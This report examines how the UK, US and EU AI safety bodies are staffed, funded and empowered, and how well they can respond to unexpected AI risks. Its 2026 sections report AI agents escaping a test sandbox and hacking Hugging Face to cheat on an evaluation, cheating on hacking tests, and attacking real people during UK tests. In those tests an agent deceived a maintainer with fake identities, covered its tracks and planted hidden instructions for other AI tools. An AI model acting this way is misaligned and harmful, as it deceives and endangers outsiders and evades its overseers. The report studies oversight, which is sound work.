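# How well government AI safety bodies can respond to unexpected risks from advanced AI

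## What these bodies are and what resilience means for them

A government AI safety body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models, enforces rules on the companies that develop them, or does both. The first date from 2023. That November, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced Britain's at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. These bodies deal with frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and focus mostly on severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Increasingly, they also have to deal with agents, AI systems that take many steps on their own using tools such as a browser or a command line.

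In much of this work, staff decide in advance which dangers matter, write tests for them and run the tests on each new model. It is less clear what happens when a model does something nobody wrote a test for, and whether the people who find out can act in time.

### The three main bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute describes itself as a research organisation, and much of its research consists of attacking models. In May 2026 The Indian Express described four of its experts working on a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax; they ran an algorithm that sent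 it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The staff then tell the developer what they found, and the developer tries to fix it, though nothing obliges it to do so. A minister's answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), likewise described the institute's job as measuring capabilities and recommending mitigations.

The American counterpart is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and it has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence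 (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current duties, which include unclassified evaluations and voluntary agreements, under which a developer shares models with the government and may stop doing so. The center must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, an unusual duty for a safety tester. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

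The European Union relies on a law, the EU AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces it on providers of general-purpose AI models, the broad class of models behind chatbots and agents. On 2 August 2026, the office gained the power to demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to frontier models, and a company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

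Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. A congressional statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ gives it "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same amount it received in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP gives a figure of about $15 million because it adds a year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both figures are small compared with its British counterpart's budget, which Mint reports as about £66 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the $10 million at about one-eighth of that budget. In October 2026 the British government promised a further £120 million, but The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not say what period the money covers,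 so it can't be converted into a yearly figure.

CAISI's headcount is less certain. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. Since UK AISI had roughly 100 people in London, this implies that CAISI had at most a little over 30 in Washington.

UK AISI has also just changed departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the transfer in July, when the prime minister broke up the science and technology department that had housed it.

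| | UK AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | 2023; re-established June 2025 | January 2024 |
| Parent | Cabinet Office (science and technology department until the 2026 transfer) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Government decision; no statute of its own | Commerce Secretary's decision; a bill before Congress would put it into law | Commission decision and the EU AI Act |
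| Latest budget | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | $10 million for fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with the loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Latest staff number | Roughly 100 (May 2026) | Perhaps 30, inferred from Transformer | 36 in the evaluation unit (July 2026); the whole office is larger |
| Can it compel access? | No | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
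| Can it block a release? | No | No | It does not approve releases in advance, but the Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model |

Japan, Singapore, Canada, India and South Korea have institutes similar to the British one. South Korea's opened in November 2024. Australia followed in 2026, after a senior British official travelled there to advise.

### Testers, regulators and investigators

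Car safety is a useful comparison because one American agency does two of the relevant jobs, testing and regulating. According to ABC News, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies in them into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. A tester finds out what a product does and reports it, which requires a copy of the product but not the legal authority a regulator needs to set standards that manufacturers must meet.

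An accident investigator works out what went wrong and recommends changes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this for plane crashes, but it cannot write rules. Congress made it fully independent of the transport department in the 1970s because an investigation may find that the regulator was at fault.

UK AISI and CAISI are testing bodies, and the AI Office is a regulator with a testing unit. Accident investigation for AI has barely started. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the British Budget of October 2026 provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to "investigate and respond to" incidents with rogue agents. Because the unit will do both, it will sometimes have to investigate its own response.

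### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting a particular danger and preventing it. Resilience means coping with unforeseen dangers after they appear and recovering from them. A society that spends money guarding against one predicted harm has less to spend on general resources, such as knowledge, spare capacity and people who can turn to a new problem, which help whichever harm occurs. Wildavsky concluded that anticipation is worthwhile where people can predict dangers well, and that elsewhere societies do better to build up general resources and learn by trial and error.

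Trial and error works only if people survive the errors, so it is a poor way to learn about dangers such as engineered pandemics. There is still reason, then, to test models in advance for known dangers, though the distinction explains why such testing is not enough.

A novel risk is a danger from an AI capability or behaviour that a safety body did not anticipate when it designed its tests and procedures. Institutional resilience is the body's ability to keep doing its job through a surprise, a loss of access or staff, or a change of political leadership. This definition is broader than Wildavsky's sense of resilience because it includes shocks to the body itself as well as to the public.

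A fixed set of tests relies entirely on anticipation. Each test is based on someone's guess, perhaps made a year earlier, about what a dangerous model would do. A body that only runs such tests has no way to notice a danger they don't cover and nobody free to investigate it. In July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models broke out of the environment in which the company was evaluating them. According to Stan, they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation. No score on that evaluation could have measured this, and someone who looked only at scores might have recorded an excellent result.

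A body's ability to notice unexpected risks depends partly on how it uses its staff. IFP's plan for a larger CAISI assumes that test suites, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, which frees the engineers for other work. That might be true of a test of what a model knows about known pathogens, but it seems unlikely for tests of agents. IFP argues more convincingly that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see how it reached its results, since a person who reads a transcript can notice something that nobody asked about. CAISI's official duties, however, direct its evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", rather than towards risks that nobody has demonstrated yet.

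### From the first sign to a decision

After a novel risk appears, the body must learn of it, get access to the model, test the model and report its findings, and then someone with authority must act. When these five response steps happen one after another, the total delay is the sum of the time each takes.

In an invented case, a developer's engineers notice on 1 March that an agent has been hiding copies of its own files on company servers. The safety body hears about it from a contact on 15 March. Lawyers settle the terms of access by 29 March. Two weeks of testing end on 12 April, and the report reaches a minister on 19 April. The minister consults other departments and acts on 10 May, 70 days after the first sign.

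If doubling the number of testers halved the testing time, which is a generous assumption, the delay would fall from 70 days to 63. No number of testers could bring it below 56. A rule that developers must report such things within two days, together with a standing agreement that gives access within one day, would save 25 days without any new hires.

In practice, a body that already has the model can start testing the day it hears of a risk, and a minister can act before the results are in. Governments can also give finished tests little weight. CAISI seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models days before the US Commerce Department restricted them both in 2026, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on what happened.

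Four features of a body largely settle how long the steps take, and the cases turn on them:

- Staff covers the number of people and what they know. Both governments compete for them with companies that pay far more. A small body can borrow some expertise, as CAISI does through a taskforce with specialists from defence, energy and health agencies.
- Access is what the body can see of a model, and how soon.
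- Power to act is the authority to make a developer do something, whether the body holds it or has to persuade someone who does.
- Continuity is whether the other three survive a new government, a reorganisation or the loss of a director. CAISI went through two directors in 2026 and has had only an acting one since.

### What testers can see

Access comes in levels, and each one lets a tester find different things.

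The public interface, which any customer can use, is good for testing safeguards. In spring 2026, UK AISI's attack team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The interface is poor for measuring capability, because when a model refuses a request, the tester cannot tell whether it could have helped. It also comes too late to prevent anything, unless the developer grants pre-deployment access, which lets outside testers use a model before its release.

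A reduced-safeguard version is a copy of the model with its refusals and filters weakened or removed. It shows what the model can do, and so what a criminal could do with it after getting past the safeguards. Testers can run such a copy in a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and measure how far it gets in an attack. They can make the copy themselves if the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the model files for anyone to download. CAISI needed nobody's permission to assess GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

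Internal documents and logs show how a developer trained a model and what the model has done inside the company. They matter most when a model behaves in ways nobody expected. The July break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, and an outsider with unlimited use of the finished model could have missed it. UK AISI also studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. If they do, further tests cannot replace records of ordinary use as a check on their behaviour. Yet the companies do not tell UK AISI's researchers how they trained their leading models, and of the three bodies, only the AI Office can demand such documents.

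### How fast is fast enough

UK AISI uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much more quickly, The Indian Express reported. Around the same time, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws across the world's networks.

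The worry soon stopped being hypothetical. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the break-in at Hugging Face came three months later. Three months after that, on 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. These incidents don't establish a rate, and the next interval could be longer. But a 70-day response, as in the invented case, would take up most of a three-month interval.

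UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after the model was announced. In the US, according to IFP, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks after its release. Budgets adjust even more slowly. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, nearly double its existing budget, but the request was already out of date when Congress considered it because officials had drawn it up before Mythos was public.

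## How Britain staffed and funded its AI Security Institute

UK AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. At first, ministers wanted the taskforce both to help British industry build such models and to study their dangers.

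The Indian Express traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". He later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, an appointment covered by the official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, so he isn't a disinterested witness.

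In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, became chair of the taskforce. He sold his Anthropic stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. By November Sunak had turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. The whole process took seven months and needed no Act of Parliament.

### Hiring inside the civil service

The institute is part of a government department and cannot employ staff itself, so the department hires them as civil servants. A 2010 law requires the department to choose most of them on merit through open competition. The rules allow exceptions for temporary posts and for secondments, in which someone works for the government temporarily but remains employed elsewhere. These exceptions suit a new team that needs experts within weeks. The taskforce's first research director, Yarin Gal, was an Oxford professor who kept his university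 post.

Others came from the companies whose models the institute tests. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in October 2024 the institute published his account of why he had joined and why other technical people should. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, interim director in spring 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute also opened an office in San Francisco to reach candidates abroad, announcing it in *Our fourth progress report* in May 2024.

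Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, far more than ordinary civil service pay. In the institute's 2025 job advertisements, each salary consisted of the standard pay for the grade plus a technical allowance. At the highest of five levels, the standard pay was £68,770 and the allowance was £76,230. The lowest level paid £65,000 to £75,000.

The institute's pay ceiling is high for the British civil service but very low by the standards of the leading AI companies. The Indian Express reported that many of the staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars. A $2 million package would be about ten times the institute's ceiling.

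The pay ceiling reflects what the civil service is prepared to pay one person, not a shortage of money, so a bigger budget would not by itself raise it. If 100 people all earned £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the institute's annual budget of about £66 million. Even with pensions and employer taxes added, the institute could probably afford to pay its most sought-after specialists considerably more.

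The latest headcount is a little vague. In October, five months after the count of roughly 100 employees, AI minister Narayan (2026) spoke of "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. If that excludes administrative and policy staff, the total is higher.

Some of these people treat the job as a government "tour of duty", which implies that they will leave. The directors have already changed. In late 2024, Ilott signed *Our First Year* as director and Leung signed it as chief technology officer. Beaumont was interim director by May 2026, and at the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's adviser on AI, and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). But Hogarth was still chair in July 2026, three years after his appointment.

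Testers also need computing power. A company's servers usually run its model during a test, but the institute needs its own machines to run open-weight models or to train versions of them with reduced safeguards. In November 2023 the government promised the institute priority access to a new group of public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, which the institute shares with researchers from universities and industry.

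### Which sums overlap

Five figures for the institute's funding are in circulation, and anyone who adds them together will count much of the money twice.

| Sum | When | Years it covers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | The start-up period | Separate from the 2025 money |
| £240 million | 2025 | Probably three or four | Probably pays for most of the annual budget |
| About £66 million | Annual budget | One | Probably not extra to the £240 million |
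| £360 million | Reported in May 2026 | Apparently everything since 2023 | Appears to include the £100 million and the £240 million |
| £120 million | October 2026 | Not stated | Additional to the rest |

The £240 million appears to be a settlement for several years, and the £66 million annual budget roughly one year's share of it, although Mint lists the two as if they were separate. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years. That fits the Treasury's 2025 spending review, which fixed day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four.

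The Indian Express reported the £360 million figure. The start-up money and the 2025 settlement account for £340 million of it, and the other £20 million may have covered part of the period between the two.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the institute's newest funding, £120 million, as "additional". This is probably a total rather than an annual sum, because the same announcement promises £10 million "per year" for studying AI's effects on jobs but does not say "per year" about the institute's money. Spread over three years, the £120 million would raise the institute's annual budget from £66 million to £106 million, an increase of about 60%. Over four years, the annual budget would be £96 million.

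### Three prime ministers

When Sunak announced the institute, his government said it would continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the need remained. This was a political promise, and Sunak lost office eight months later, but Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the institute and gave it the 2025 settlement. Leung, one of the institute's most senior people, also became Starmer's adviser on AI.

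Labour changed the institute's name, as Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech.

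Critics saw the institute's shift from safety to security as a retreat. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* collected complaints that safety covers more than security, including a jibe from the technology site The Register about "biased, racist AI".

In practice the institute seems to have lost little. Its tests of April 2024, ten months before the renaming, already covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models acting on their own. Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", and Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. The institute also continued some work on social questions, and later in 2025 it published a study showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. Still, the episode shows that a minister can remove a subject from the institute's remit in a speech.

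A more disruptive change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the institute's parent department on his first day. Responsibility for the institute went to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new unit that combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office, so some announcements name the office and others the Cabinet Office. The office also houses an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*, will use AI to boost growth and improve public services.

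Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision to abolish the department "a big mistake". By September he had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic, though he had no obvious commercial reason to defend a Whitehall department. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, considered the department's creation a rare example of a reorganisation that ministers had thought through.

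In SC Media UK, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic questioned whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated once different parts of government were responsible for them. The institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a model that can find software flaws is a problem for both, so a delay in passing on a warning would matter.

The move also had possible benefits. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* described it as creating a stronger centre for AI policy, close to the prime minister. The institute also kept a minister who already knew it. Kanishka Narayan had been a junior minister in the old department since September 2025, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, and Burnham promoted him to minister for AI with a seat at cabinet.

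So far the institute has kept working. It gave evidence to Parliament in October, and the Treasury announced the new money later that month. At the end of November its website still described it as part of the department that Burnham had abolished in July, though this is harmless. Raconteur cited industry estimates that the reorganisation could set work back six months, a period that would not end until January 2027, and resignations could take longer to show.

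### A body without a statute

Olivia Shen, who directs a technology programme at an Australian think tank, told reporters that the British institute had become a template for other countries. They can copy its budget, its technical allowance and its practice of hiring from AI companies. Its legal position is less attractive to copy, because no Act of Parliament established the institute and a prime minister could close it, merge it or give it different work without a parliamentary vote.

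The argument for setting up the institute without its own law is speed. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, was created by law. The government introduced the bill in March 2021, and the agency began work 22 months later, in January 2023. If the AI institute had needed its own law, it might have missed its first two years of testing. Not having one also let Kyle add a criminal misuse team without asking Parliament to change the law.

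A second advantage is that companies, which give the institute their models voluntarily, may trust it more because it cannot fine them. The Indian Express reported that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. Trust may explain this, but Anthropic may simply have wanted the best available testers.

Much of the early speed, though, came from a prime minister who cared about the subject and was willing to fund it. Establishing a research body in law need not make it slow. The ARIA Act frees the Advanced Research and Invention Agency from some procurement rules. In a proposal quoted in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, the Institute sought similar freedoms for a national AI laboratory, arguing that an ordinary public laboratory would struggle. The Act also prevents ministers from dissolving the agency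 during its first ten years, while UK AISI has no comparable protection.

Closing the institute would be embarrassing and everyone would notice, so the greater danger is probably that a government steers it away from an awkward subject or delays a report, which would be easier. Outsiders might not find out, because the institute already keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. The office that now houses the institute is also supposed to spread AI through the public sector, which gives the government another reason to interfere. Ministers also want things from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new government biosecurity laboratory, twice the £100 million that the Treasury is putting in. None of this shows that anyone has interfered with the institute's findings. Narayan's *Artificial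 intelligence update* (2026) used the institute's test results to warn Parliament how quickly models were improving.

Labour ministers were drafting a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and to turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day, according to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The campaign group ControlAI also says that the government promised the AI Security Institute statutory status in its response to a 2025 action plan on AI. The bill never came, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted after the incidents of summer 2026.

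After those incidents, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors because earlier laws had failed for lack of enforcement. The comparison points to a weakness in the current arrangement, because the Act of Parliament that created those inspectors gave them the right to enter factories, whereas Narayan's experts must be invited.

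*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contained the most detailed proposal. The MPs praised the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but found that its work depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent. They argued that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access to models or the disclosure of incidents, and does not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

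The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would have the power to pause dangerous training or prohibit a release. ControlAI would instead make the institute itself the regulator. The committee's version would have the advantage of letting companies keep talking fairly freely to the testers, though they would know the findings might reach the regulator. It would also leave the institute as easy to close as it is today, unless the bill gave it a legal basis too.

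A different bill is already before the Commons. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September, and ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing the authorities. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and the government does not back this one.

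On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that developers should have to report incidents and let independent experts assess how they manage risks. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's help in evaluating models. But IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that he presented these safeguards as the basis for an international agreement, which he hopes to conclude at a summit in Manchester in November 2027.

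## How the British institute tested unexpected capabilities in 2026

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered two years of research on more than 30 frontier models. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute found that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. It also saw early signs that models might act autonomously, but only under tightly controlled conditions, and no model did anything harmful spontaneously.

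The institute therefore began 2026 with good measurements of models' hacking skill but no example of a model misbehaving on its own initiative. By August it had nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time and caught AI agents attacking strangers from the institute's computers.

### Mythos Preview and the 32-step range

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its results six days later. Its main test was the 32-step attack simulation, which it calls "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network, then must explore it and take it over completely. The institute estimated, rather than measured, that a skilled person would need 20 hours to do this.

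The institute also uses shorter exercises called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. A real attack needs many such successes in a row, so small failure rates compound. If the steps were independent and a model succeeded at each one 95% of the time, it would complete a 32-step attack only about 19% of the time.

According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. It failed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, but it got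 stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

Nobody defended either range, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access. Sceptics, whose case Epoch AI reviewed, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The institute's tests support the comparison, since GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on an advanced set of expert tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because public versions of models usually have filters that the institute's testers switch off.

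The two announcements were six days apart, but the work may have taken longer. The institute later called it "pre-deployment testing", so its staff may have had the model before 7 April. Even so, they depended on things that already existed.

The range probably took longest to prepare. In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the institute acknowledges that the security company helped design and build its ranges. By late March the institute had run seven models on two of them. Without those earlier results, an average of 22 steps would have been hard to interpret. A later range took five months to build. If The Last Ones had taken as long and the institute had started building it on the day of the announcement, testing could not have begun until September.

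Access also depended on earlier work. In September 2025 UK AISI described its voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing, and two months later it reported on a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, so it did not have to negotiate with Anthropic from scratch in April. The institute also needed people with permission to handle a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. British security vetting can take months, so a body that waits until a model appears to begin vetting its testers will start too late.

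### Forecasts that fell behind

In May the institute explained how its estimate of progress had changed. It measures a model's hacking skill by its time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

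The February estimate is fairly reliable. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, imply 4.2 months for software tasks. Measurements of the newest models are much less reliable. Only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the institute could not use them to find the limit of the model's abilities.

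Anthropic had meanwhile supplied a newer version, or checkpoint, of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. The model's name had not changed, so a body that tests each named model once could end up describing a version its developer has already improved.

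The institute said in April that it would build better-defended ranges. It spent five months on the hardest one, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a research company's network, with modern protections and no deliberate weakness. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete way in, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on every attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

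| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (2 of 10 in the institute's first report) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
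| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy was easier than its designers intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network also had no security team to respond to an attack, only automated defences. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, though it presumably had the same advantage.

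### The 122 runs of July

The institute knew what it was looking for in all of these tests. In late July, it made an unexpected finding while running what it considered a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. The intrusion at Hugging Face had become public only days earlier.

Between 25 and 28 July, seven models attacked the two ranges 122 times in all. The institute gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also used versions without the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were common practice in such tests, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

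In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and some agents reused accounts that another agent had left for them, so the runs were not independent.

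The worst actions involved an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. An agent submitted malicious code and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people and left hidden instructions where other AI tools might pick them up.

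The institute discovered this through its general security monitoring, not through test scores. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, but nobody had been watching the agents while they worked. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the institute told the public on 4 August. A week is quick for a body reporting its own failure, although the institute did not need anyone's permission to examine its own machines.

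The institute said it had not anticipated behaviour this extensive and severe. It had some warning, however. On 21 July it had reported that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been trying to cheat on a test. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

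### Whether the testing endangered outsiders

The agents approached people who had not agreed to take part in a hacking test. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but these people were protected largely by their own caution. One person who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. The institute said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote more bluntly that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

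The agents' instructions were partly to blame. OpenAI stressed that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But the institute had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet, because this had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution.

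Clearer instructions might not have helped much. In October the institute's researchers replayed part of the incident with Mythos 5 and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often, even after agreeing that the attack would be harmful, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Because these replays started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, the 83% cannot be compared with the 21% of complete runs in July.

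Staff at the institute must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these tests. The institute also promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that each task has a solution. It reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Some of these changes were in place for Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the institute ran all of those tests with the internet off, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that it monitored the models separately to keep them within bounds. Testing offline was worthwhile because the institute's review of the range had missed the router error. Without an outside connection, that error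 spoiled part of a measurement but put no one outside at risk. Offline tests are somewhat less realistic, since an agent that cannot download a criminal's usual tools may do worse than a criminal's agent would.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

The institute then designed a test based on what it had learned from the July incident. It put agents in simulations with imitation developers and open-source projects, so that an agent that strayed from its task could do no damage. It ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model, again with the hacking filters off.

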